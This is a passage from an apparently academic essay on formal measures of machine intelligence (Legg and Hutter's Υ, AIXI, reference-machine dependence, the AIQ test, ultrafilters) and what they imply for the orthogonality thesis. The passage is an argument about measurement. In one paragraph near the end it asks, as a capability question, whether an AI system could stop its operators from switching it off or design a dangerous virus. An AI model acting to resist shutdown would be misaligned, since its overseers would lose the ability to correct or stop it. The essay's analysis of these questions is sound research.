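Leike and Hutter prove that every other agent is Pareto optimal too. If a rival does better than some agent in one environment, the two must act differently after some history. We can define a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history, then gives full reward forever if the next action is the one the first agent would take and no reward otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it does not do at least as well as the first agent in every environment.

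In the coin game, for example, the buddy environment for a player who always says "none" gives full reward forever to anyone whose first guess is "none". A player who always says "one" wins more money with fair coins but gets no reward in this environment. A program for a buddy environment has to store only a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the agent it favours is not.

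Buddy environments may be very complex and unnatural, and simplicity weights would make some of them hardly count. But we would still have to choose which weights to use. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence" that depends on the choice of machine.

### Why prediction survives and action does not

The same universal prior works well for prediction on any machine. Ray Solomonoff, who introduced the prior in the 1960s, used it to predict sequences of symbols. His method weights every program by its simplicity, discards those that disagree with the symbols so far, and predicts the next symbol from the rest. If a computer program generates the sequence, the number of mistakes the method makes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity.

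Suppose the complexity is 100 bits on one machine and 150 on another. The limit on the number of mistakes is then 50% higher on the second machine. On either machine, though, the limit covers the entire infinite sequence, so the method eventually stops making mistakes.

The protection is weaker for predictors that only approximate this ideal, as any real system must. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies a predictor trained on environments drawn from one machine's prior and tested on environments drawn from another's. The predictor's guarantee keeps the same form, but the part due to imperfect training can grow by a factor of about 4^c, where the machines' complexities differ by up to c bits. For a difference of up to 10 bits, that is about a million.

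Even an ideal agent has no such guarantee for its actions. A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, so it learns from every mistake, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. The dogmatic AIXI never disobeys, so it never corrects its mistaken belief about what would happen if it did.

AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour, whatever its prior. A dogmatic AIXI could therefore predict everything that happens to it almost perfectly and still have a score close to the minimum. It would score very highly if we instead measured intelligence by how accurately an agent predicts its experiences.

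An agent, unlike a predictor, can also lose all future reward through a single mistake. In the environment that punishes "left", the first action determines that reward, and an agent that learns this one cycle later can do nothing about it.

An agent could correct more of its false beliefs by exploring, but exploring means giving up reward now for a possible gain later. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start exploiting its beliefs almost immediately, when most of them still come from its prior. Everitt and colleagues note the same difficulty in searching for a maximum, where each choice affects both what the searcher learns and how well it does.

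Leike and Hutter mention two cases that support this explanation. In the first, AIXI cares only about the next reward, and it predicts sequences well on any reference machine because no threat about the distant future can deter it. The second is a class of environments in which the agent can observe the complete state and can always return to any state it has left. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as it gets older, it does as well as possible in the long run whatever prior it started with, because no mistake is permanent and it never becomes too short-sighted to look for a better option.

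Extra exploration can remove the dependence on the prior in general. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, explores more than it would if it only maximized expected reward. Its performance approaches the best possible on average over time, in every computable environment and on every reference machine. To achieve this, it has to try actions that, given its evidence, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

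Even then, "the best possible" means the best possible from wherever the agent has ended up. If it falls into a pit it can't escape, where every action is equally useless, it is doing as well as anything could there.

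## Whether a single goal-free scale can be recovered

The results most damaging to a single scale come from strange reference machines. On one of Hibbard's machines, a one-bit program runs a favoured environment. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machine gives most of its weight to a world that punishes any departure from a foolish policy. Nobody would base an intelligence test on either. If some principle ruled out such machines, and all the remaining ones ranked agents in the same order, Υ could still be a single scale of intelligence.

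### Small machines

Legg and Hutter suggest choosing a reference machine with few states and symbols. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, works along a tape by following a table. For each combination of internal state and symbol read, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. With 4 states and 6 symbols, the table has 24 entries, each with 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 possible values, so it can hold at most about 134 bits of information. A machine with a long list of AIXI's moves built into it needs a much bigger table.

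This blocks the more elaborate ways of rigging a machine, but a small change can still distort the scores. Hibbard's construction did so by adding eight bits to every ordinary program. A small machine can also be biased without being rigged. Ozelim and Zenil's, for example, is biased against outputs that begin with a 1.

A machine can also be small in several ways. Legg and Veness built their practical test on a tape machine with eight instructions. They compare it with an older test, the C-test, whose machine has no tape and keeps its symbols in three registers, or memory slots. We can't tell which machine is simpler by counting states and symbols, and the two will not give environments the same weights.

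### Machines that imitate each other

Another idea, which goes back to Hutter, is to start with one natural-looking machine and admit only machines close to it. Two machines are close if each can run the other's programs after reading a short translation program.

Leike and Hutter calculated how close their bad machines are to an ordinary one, measured by the extra bits one machine needs to imitate the other. The dogmatic machine can run any ordinary program with −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs a description of itself, of ε and of the foolish policy, and a policy like "do nothing" has a very short description. The machine that gives all agents the same score for ten cycles needs only 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs.

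We could set the limit at 6 bits, which would exclude the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01. It would still admit the one with ε = 1/8, which needs only 3 bits. With that machine's prior, AIXI follows the foolish policy as long as it expects more than an eighth of the maximum reward. A program that translates one ordinary programming language into another usually takes thousands of bits, so a limit strict enough to exclude the dogmatic machines would exclude almost everything else too. We would also still have to choose the machine to start from. If we started from a dogmatic machine, machines close to it would pass the test and the ordinary machine might fail.

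In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller (not Cannon's co-author) looked for a method that needs no starting point. He compares two machines and a string of a million random bits. On the "nice" machine, the shortest program for the string is about a million bits long. The "bad" machine prints the string when given the program "0". Given a "1" followed by an ordinary program, it runs that program. The bad machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the nice one, but the nice machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one. Perhaps unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to imitate.

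Müller turns this into a random walk between machines by feeding a machine one random bit at a time. Once the bad machine has read a "1", it behaves exactly like the nice machine, so the walk has moved there. It could move back only if a particular sequence of about a million bits came up. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights for the machines. Averaging over all machines with these weights would give each string, or each environment, a complexity that depended on no particular machine.

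Müller proved that no such shares exist for the set of all universal machines. The set contains an endless chain of machines in which each is very likely to turn into the next, with a probability that rises quickly towards 1 along the chain. If the probabilities were 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, a random walk that entered the chain would have about a 58 per cent chance of never leaving it, so the walk drifts away and never settles. Müller compares this to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

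He also gives a proof that better explains the failure. Swapping two of a machine's outputs gives another machine, which prints the description of the coin game whenever the original would have printed the description of a chess environment, and vice versa. If one machine can imitate another, then the swapped version of the first can imitate the swapped version of the second using the same bits. The walk therefore behaves the same way on the swapped machines as on the originals, so a machine and its swapped version would need equal weights. But there are infinitely many ways of swapping outputs, and infinitely many machines cannot all have the same positive weight.

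For some restricted sets of machines, the walk does settle. But swapping the outputs of every machine in such a set gives another set that works just as well and reverses which of chess and the coin game is simpler. Müller argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will meet the same difficulty. The fact that swapping adds a complication doesn't make the unswapped machines the natural ones, because describing them in terms of the swapped machines adds a complication too.

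### A language for this world

Hibbard proposed basing the reference machine on an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, rather than looking for a neutral machine. Suppose a thermometer reads 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 on successive days. The trend has a short description in a language with addition, but not in one where the readings are three unrelated symbols. Numbers describe much of the physical world, so with numerical operations, environments that resemble it have shorter programs and therefore get more weight.

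Legg and Veness had the same effect in mind when they discussed which machine to use. On a machine like Lisp, a programming language built around lists, environments that are easy to describe with lists would count for more, and the quickest way to raise an agent's score would be to improve it on those problems. On a machine like Prolog, a language for logical reasoning, environments with logical rules would count for more. They also imagined a complex machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. In the extreme case, each challenge would get a weight equal to its chance of coming up in reality.

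This is a sensible aim, and it probably comes closer than Υ to what most people mean by intelligence. But there are many ordinary numerical languages, and each new built-in function makes some environments simpler to describe. An agent adapted to a world with different physics would also do badly on such a scale, even if it learned and planned as well as any agent here. Hibbard accepts that the scale comes from human experience, writing that the definition of intelligence ultimately depends on the intuition we develop "from using our minds in the physical world".

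### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness call their practical test the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Its environments are random programs in BF, a deliberately minimal language, and they had to make many small decisions to adapt the programs for this use. Each program reads the agent's recent actions and outputs a reward symbol followed by an observation symbol. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol. They discarded programs that never read or never wrote anything, and any that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle.

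To see how much such details matter, Legg and Veness repeated the test with different numbers of symbols, with the reward and observation in the opposite order, and with more computing time. The overall pattern stayed the same. But these were all small changes to one machine, and they say they have "only provided one data point". They were encouraged that it was the first machine they had tried.

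Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the test. The four simpler learning agents scored much as they had in the original, but MC-AIXI, the most sophisticated agent, did not. Changing the number of available actions also had some effect, unlike in the original. Vadinský concludes that the test seems reliable, but that it depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tried two newer learning methods based on neural networks. With enough training, they reached about the same top score as an older method, but after short training the scores were far apart, so the length of the trials can also change how agents compare.

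None of these experiments used a machine very different from BF, but a related experiment hints at what might happen with a different set of environments. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and a simple program in small worlds with three, six or nine states and random connections between them. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than the program, which just keeps a table of what has led to reward. They suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit people. They are probably right, but they are then judging the test by whether it gives the expected ranking, so they can't also use it to show that the ranking is correct.

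Legg and Hutter suggested letting agents practise on sample environments before the test, so that an agent with unsuitable initial beliefs could adjust. Legg and Veness expected that AIXI would then score highly on any machine. Leike and Hutter's later work makes this doubtful. If agents practise by choosing actions and seeing what happens, a dogmatic AIXI would stick to its policy during practice too and learn nothing about the alternatives. Practice also doesn't help us decide what a test's weights should be, since it only helps agents adapt to them.

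### Comparing agents without weights

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares agents without weighting environments, by treating the environments as voters in an election. An environment votes for agent A if A earns more reward there than agent B, for B if B earns more, and for a tie if they earn the same. The margin is ignored because multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 would increase the margin without changing anything else.

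Adding up the votes doesn't work, because there are infinitely many voters. A might win in all the even-numbered environments and B in all the odd-numbered ones. Alexander therefore uses an *ultrafilter*, a rule that specifies which sets of voters are large enough to decide the election. It has to satisfy a few conditions:

- For any set of voters, either that set or the set of all the others wins, but not both.
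- Adding voters to a winning set never makes it lose.
- If two sets both win, the voters who belong to both also form a winning set.

Under such a rule, any two agents are either equally intelligent or one is more intelligent than the other, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A scale needs both properties. Some ultrafilters are dictatorships, in which a single environment decides everything. With infinitely many environments, there are also *free* ultrafilters, which have no dictator.

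Unfortunately, mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but cannot give an example of one. There are many, and they can produce different rankings. If A wins the even-numbered environments and B wins the odd-numbered ones, A is more intelligent under some free ultrafilters and B under others. The ranking also never depends on any finite set of environments, so results in chess, the coin game and every other environment that anyone will ever run have no effect on it. Υ has the opposite fault, because a few environments can determine almost the whole score.

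Combining two agents also gives an odd result. Suppose agent A does better than agent B in environments whose first observation is an even number, and B does better in the rest. A third agent that looked at the first observation and then acted like whichever of them is better would do at least as well as each of them everywhere, and better than each in many environments. Yet Alexander proves that this third agent always ties with one of the two in intelligence. He calls the ultrafilter a "catch-all parameter" that stands in for hidden choices, such as how much risk an intelligent agent should take. The comparison still depends on those choices, but nobody can inspect them.

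*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) discusses Hibbard's measure of intelligence, which avoids environments. Agents compete at predicting sequences, and an agent is rated more intelligent if it can defeat competitors whose running times grow faster. The paper calls Hibbard's way of measuring growth "somewhat arbitrary". Other ways of measuring growth classify agents differently, even though all the agents are trying to win the same game.

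Some properties don't depend on the machine, such as getting close to the best possible performance in the long run. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that Thompson sampling, a method of exploration, has this property. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it currently thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. But an agent either has this property or lacks it. One that took an hour to get close to the best performance and one that took a thousand years would both have it, so the property doesn't give us levels of intelligence.

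### Simplicity and vocabulary

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, thinks searching for the right machine is a mistake, because complexity is a property of the interpreter, not of the thing it describes. He calls the interpreter an *abstraction layer*. It has a vocabulary of basic statements, each true in some states of the world and false in others, and the complexity of a description is the number of basic statements it needs.

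For example, if the vocabulary includes "cold" and "dry" but no single word for weather that is both, describing such weather takes two words. If we add the word "crisp" for it, the description takes one. Bennett considers a vocabulary with a word for every possible set of states, which he takes to be the situation when there is no interpreter. Every description then takes one word, so everything is equally simple.

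Simple explanations do tend to work better in practice, and Bennett attributes this to how vocabularies arise. People design programming languages to say useful things briefly, and natural selection shapes organisms in much the same way, so broadly useful statements end up with short forms. On this view, Occam's razor works because a person or process has already adapted the language to a set of goals.

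Bennett replaces simplicity with *weakness*. A statement's weakness is the number of ways to extend it with words from the vocabulary without contradiction, counting the statement itself. He advises choosing the weakest rule that fits the evidence, so that it is no more specific than necessary. In his earlier experiments, weak rules generalised to new cases 110 to 500 per cent better than simple ones.

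Weakness depends on the vocabulary too. Suppose the words are "warm", "cold", "hot" and "mild", and that "hot" and "mild" are the two kinds of warm weather. "Warm" can stand alone or with either of these, so its weakness is 3, while the weakness of "cold" is 1. If we replace "hot" and "mild" with "chilly" and "freezing", "cold" has a weakness of 3 and "warm" has a weakness of 1, although the weather is the same. Bennett's proof that weakness is the best guide also assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He defends this by saying that the environment itself contains no value judgements, but a list of all tasks still has to be written in some vocabulary.

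### Weights on goals

Bennett's account of vocabularies matters for orthogonality because an environment includes a goal. The two chess environments from earlier, one rewarding checkmate and the other rewarding keeping the rooks in the corners, differ only in their goals, so any difference in their weights comes from how many bits it takes to state those goals. In a language with a built-in test for checkmate, stating the first goal might take 3 bits and the second 13. Success at giving checkmate would then count 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as much as success at keeping the rooks in the corners. In a language with a short command for checking which piece is on which square, but no built-in test for checkmate, success with the rooks could count more.

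Weights for environments are therefore also weights for goals. Goertzel's measure has a separate weight, γ, for each goal, so anyone can see and dispute it. In Υ, the weights for goals are part of the factor 2^(−K) and come from the reference machine.

The goals that get the most weight on a simple machine are not ones people care about. In BF, a program with three instructions can read an action and write it out twice, as the reward and the observation. This rewards the agent for choosing actions with high numbers (or low numbers, when the test reverses the rewards). A program that rewards making paperclips has negligible weight because it has to specify a world with steel in it and a test for what counts as a paperclip. So does a program that rewards human welfare. Success at simple goals can still be good evidence of skill at learning and planning, but someone who wanted to know how well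 an agent would run a hospital might reasonably choose other weights.

We can't avoid the choice by comparing agents environment by environment. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, so a brilliant agent and one that always presses the same button each do better than the other in some environment. To call the brilliant one more intelligent, we have to give some environments more weight or leave some out. Until we do, "more intelligent" and "any level of intelligence" have no meaning within this framework.

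### The thesis on a stated scale

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can accept all this and restate the thesis for one scale at a time, as the claim that more or less any level on that scale could go with more or less any final goal.

Whether this works depends on what "goal-free" means. It could mean that the scale is neutral between the goals it tests, or that an agent's score doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. A typing test isn't neutral, since it gives marks for typing and none for singing. But it can measure a typist's speed equally well whether she wants to write novels or forge wills, as long as she is trying to type quickly. The choice of machine prevents Υ from being neutral between goals, but the orthogonality thesis requires only a scale on which agents with different final goals can get the same score. A capacity definition provides one, because it measures what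 an agent could do if it had a reason to try.

The generalist and the specialist from the earlier example show the difference. Suppose another agent has all the generalist's skills but wants only paperclips. Score each agent by how much reward it would collect if someone gave it whatever it wants in return.

| Agent | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist, wants reward | 0.244 | 0.356 |
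| Generalist, wants paperclips | 0.244 | 0.356 |
| Specialist, wants reward | 0.069 | 0.509 |

The specialist is less intelligent than the generalist on one machine and more intelligent on the other, but the two generalists are equal on every machine. Yudkowsky's story about the alien who pays for paperclips doesn't depend on a choice of weights either. If the story shows that a planner's skill can serve a different goal, this holds on every scale that measures such skill.

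The restated thesis is still not true by definition, because somebody might discover that nothing reaches the higher levels of a given scale without caring about knowledge or other people. It would be trivially true on some scales, though. On Leike and Hutter's machine that gives all short-lived agents the same score, there is only one level. To say anything interesting, a defender has to name a scale with high levels that are difficult to reach, and should name it in advance. Otherwise, whenever an agent with a strange goal did badly, the defender could switch to a scale on which it did well.

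Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence covers only domains "of interest", presumably of interest to us, so it already includes a choice of which domains count.

### Power in the actual world

Another reply is that the arguments about AI concern what a machine could do in our world, so they do not depend on a scale of intelligence. If we consider only this world, we no longer have to weight infinitely many possible ones, and a machine that would do well only under other laws of physics poses no threat.

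*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* describes a similar approach. If different kinds of intelligence can't be compared, it may be more useful to ask how dangerous a system is to other agents, or how efficient it is in its own surroundings. These questions are about relations between particular agents, so answering them doesn't require a universal scale.

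To compare how powerful people are in general, we still have to weight outcomes by how much they matter, because people are powerful in different ways. A central banker can cause a recession and a general can take a city, but neither can do what the other does. Power also depends on circumstances. Two copies of the same program have the same skills, but if one controls a factory and the other runs on an isolated computer, only the first can make many paperclips.

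More specific questions don't have this problem. We don't need to put all of a system's abilities on one scale to ask whether it could prevent its operators from switching it off, or design a dangerous virus if it tried. The orthogonality thesis then becomes the claim that a system with these abilities could have more or less any final goal. This claim is narrower than Bostrom's, but it is enough to answer someone who thinks such a system would be bound to have good intentions.

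### Human tasks and composite scores

For most practical purposes, people compare AI systems on tasks that people do. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should drop the word "intelligence" and measure generality. They define a model's generality as its average performance over a set of tasks:

generality of M = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

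Here f(t) is the model's performance on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. This has the same form as Υ, with Q in place of the weights 2^(−K), but the evaluator has to choose Q openly.

They offer some evidence that the choice of tasks matters. Models that do better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many researchers treat as a test of general intelligence, do not necessarily do better on LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences. They also imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One aims for good performance in all three, while another prepares only for handball and badminton and ends up with a robot that can't play polo.

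Suppose the all-rounder scores 0.6 in each sport, while the other robot scores 0.9 in handball, 0.9 in badminton and 0 in polo. With equal weights, both average 0.6. If polo gets half the weight and the other sports a quarter each, the all-rounder wins by 0.6 to 0.45. If polo gets a fifth and the others two fifths each, the all-rounder loses by 0.6 to 0.72. Rankings on any index that averages several benchmarks into one number can depend on the weights in the same way. Such an index can still be useful, as long as its users know the weights and want roughly the same mixture of abilities.

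Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences, such as whether a model fails on easy tasks or hard ones. They therefore propose looking at how its success changes with difficulty, and define a second measure of generality as 1 divided by the spread of its successes over the range of difficulty. A small spread is supposed to indicate predictable, general performance. But suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 10. The first has a spread of about 0.29 and the second about 9.1, so the formula makes the weaker model more than 30 times as general. The formula can't serve as a scale of ability by itself. It also requires a measure of difficulty, which Dhar and colleagues base on the resources a task requires, and these may depend on who or what is doing it.

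Human tasks do give the orthogonality thesis a clear meaning. It would say that a system could be as good as we like at the work people do and still have more or less any final goal. But the tasks have to be chosen carefully. Comforting a friend or judging a dispute requires understanding what people value, which a system could do without sharing those values. If the tasks also included being kind when nobody is watching, a system with cruel goals could not get full marks, and the thesis would be false by definition, as it is on Stoddard's account of intelligence.

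### One intelligence or many

Some people will feel that a stated scale leaves out what matters, because they think intelligence is a real property that tests measure more or less well. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* calls this view intelligence realism. Realists hold that people, animals and machines all have a single universal capacity in different degrees. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and its surroundings, and that no common ranking is possible. The paper uses Legg and Hutter's formula as an example of realism, because adding up weighted results from different environments assumes that the environments are comparable.

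The way desert ants navigate illustrates the disagreement. The ants keep track of the distance and direction they have travelled to work out a direct path home. This works very well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where obstacles block the direct path and landmarks are more useful. Realists can say that ants and forest animals solve the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that "the problem" is a human description of what the animals do, and that different agents in different surroundings have different problems.

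The results about reference machines do not settle this. They show that the mathematics doesn't determine a single scale, as a pluralist would expect. But a realist can say that nature determines one even though the mathematics doesn't, just as probability theory doesn't determine how likely rain is. The realist would then have to say what in nature fixes the weights. The obvious candidate is the structure of the physical world, but a scale based on that would be Hibbard's proposal or something like it, so it would still favour some goals over others.

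The paper acknowledges that pluralism has its own difficulty. If any way of coping with one's surroundings counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. A consistent pluralist would also consider the orthogonality thesis ill-formed as Bostrom states it, because pluralism denies that there are levels of intelligence. But a pluralist can still rank chess players by their results and chemists by what they can synthesise, and can ask, for each skill, whether a very high level of it is compatible with wanting something terrible.
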